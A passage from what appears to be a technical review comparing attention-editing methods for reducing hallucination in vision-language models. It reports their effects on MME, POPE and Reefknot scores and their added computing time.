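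| Qwen2.5-VL | 100.7 → 102.9 | 52.5 → 55.5 | 92.5 → 89.0 | 47.5 → 46.0 |

All three models improved on commonsense and calculation but got worse on translation and code. However, the translation and code categories have only 40 questions each, so even the 11-point drop on LLaVA amounts to a few answers.

More attention to the image doesn't reliably help with relations between objects either. When Gong and colleagues gradually increased PAI's boost on LLaVA-1.5, F1 on POPE rose steadily, by 3.1 points in total. The Reefknot score improved with a mild boost but fell back to about where it started as the boost increased. Extra attention evidently helps the model recognise objects more than it helps it work out how they are related.

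Researchers often report that their own edits leave general abilities intact. Kim and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL-2.5 had similar MME profiles before and after the edit, and Gong and colleagues reported that IVE improved scores in all four MME categories on all three models. Both methods adjust value vectors, and IVE changes them only slightly, so these results don't show that strongly boosting attention is equally harmless. MACI, which switches off heads in the decoder, however, made InternVL3 and LLaVA-7B less accurate on neutral questions.

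Computing time depends mostly on whether a method runs the model twice. In Gong and colleagues' timings on LLaVA-1.5, VCD took 2.6 times as long as the unedited model, while IVE, which needs one run, added about 7%. PAI's second run leaves out the 576 image tokens, so it should take less time than VCD's.
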